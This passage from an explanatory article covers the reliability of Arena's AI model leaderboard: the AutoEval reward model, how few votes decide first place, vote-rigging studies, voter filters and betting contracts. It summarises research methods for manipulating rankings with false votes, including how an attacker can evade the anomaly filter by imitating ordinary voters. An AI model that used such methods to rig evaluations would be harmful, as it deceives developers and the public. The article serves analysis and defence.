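Arena's other addition, AutoEval, went live on 30 July and is designed to reproduce human votes, with all their biases. It uses a reward model, an AI model that has learned from millions of Arena votes to score answers as people would. According to Arena, a test of a new model has four steps:

1. Arena takes real prompts and one model's answers from its battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
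3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these artificial votes with the human votes on other models and calculates a score.

This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

Arena trained a reward model, AutoEval, on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the human one. Because the models varied widely in strength, this is only weak evidence that AutoEval orders the top ten correctly. Arena's figures for pairs of models are more useful. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart.

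By that standard, AutoEval could probably have identified Argon as the leader over Opus 5.5 in week 42. It couldn't have determined the order from second to sixth place, where only 6 points separated the models.

AutoEval scores can also go out of date as people's tastes change, and a reward model can learn biases from its training data. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to significantly bias a model's preferences.

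### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores.

| Data | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
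|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Web development | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the first case, one GPT-4 version had surprisingly lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two votes moved that version past another GPT-4 version into first place.

The study shows how close the two leaders were, but not how likely the ranking was to be wrong. The researchers chose the most damaging votes after seeing the results, and random errors would rarely produce the same pattern. In the same study, removing only 17 of about 110,000 games changed the leader of a basketball ranking.

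Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench, a fixed test, was more robust because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, so its top two may be further apart.

Argon's lead in week 42 was much harder to overturn than the two-vote result might suggest. As a rough estimate, removing one win near an even match lowers a model's score by about 350/n points, where n is its number of votes. Argon had 4,892 votes, so each win was worth about 0.07 points, and erasing its 18-point lead would have required removing around 250 wins, or about 5% of its votes. In July, by contrast, removing about 20 votes would have reversed Claude Fable 5's 1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

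### Deliberate manipulation

Adding false votes is a more realistic threat than losing real ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by security researchers working with Arena's developers, tested false voting on a simulated copy of the site with about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker could usually tell which model had written an answer and always voted for the same model.

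Moving a leading model up one place usually took fewer than 1,000 false votes, and moving one from fifth to first took about 3,100. But Arena chooses the models for each battle, so the attacker had to go through many battles that didn't include the target model. Moving the second-placed model to first took about 700 votes and 45,000 battles.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach. In the paper's simulation, hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank. The Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together, so even a vote between two other models can slightly affect the target model's score.

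Careless votes can also distort the rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) tested three models and found that making 10% of votes hostile moved all of them by more than four places. Huang and colleagues report that replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

New models' scores are the easiest to manipulate because they are based on few votes. A few hundred false votes could probably have put Opus 5.5 ahead of Argon in week 42 if no filter had caught them. The same number would barely change the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which had far more votes.

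### Filters and other defences

Arena filters out conversations that reveal a model's identity, which blocks the simplest way to target a model. It has also tested a filter for unusual voters. This filter compares each of a voter's votes with past votes on the same two models, then combines the results to check whether the voter's choices as a whole are too unusual to be due to chance.

In a trial with 25 normal and 25 abnormal voters, the stricter setting flagged 14 voters, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 abnormal voters. The test was fairly easy because the abnormal voters typed gibberish or repeated the same word many times.

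In the study with Arena's developers, the filter failed to catch an attacker who imitated ordinary voters on every battle that didn't involve the target model. Publishing slightly altered scores made the imitation easier to detect but also made the public ranking less accurate.

Making false votes harder to cast looks more promising. In January 2025, Arena already had bot protection and limits on each user's activity, and was adding a login and more bot checks. These measures would not stop a company that hired many people, but they make a large campaign slower and more expensive.

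LMArena promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. The data could also help someone imitate normal voting. On balance, publishing is probably still right, because outsiders can use the data to look for suspicious patterns.

On a smaller site, *RSI Arena* (2026) counted only votes from people who had had time to read both answers. This and its other checks removed almost a quarter of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. Arena's two filters from July 2025 together remove less than 15%, though they target different problems from RSI Arena's checks.

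### Betting on the rankings

People also bet on Arena's rankings. The betting site Polymarket has a contract, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, that pays out according to Arena's leaderboard. Contracts on the second- and third-best AI companies at the end of October 2026 also specified the overall text board as their source.

The known sums traded are small to moderate. Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* had about $14,000 in trades across 14 companies by mid-May. A contract on whether the French company Mistral would lead at the end of January 2026 had about $266,000. These totals count every trade, so the amount anyone could win by changing the result was smaller.

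If two companies' models have the same rank, some betting contracts break the tie by unrounded score, then by alphabetical order. A bettor can therefore win or lose everything on a gap far smaller than the margin of error. A few false votes would also have the most effect when the gap is that small. Two contracts for July 2026 used different versions of the ranking, one with style control and one without, so they could have had different winners.

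Even so, manipulating votes to win a bet of this size would be a poor investment for most people. Inside knowledge may be the bigger problem, because an employee who has seen a developer's private test results could use them to bet on a new model's rank without manipulating any votes.
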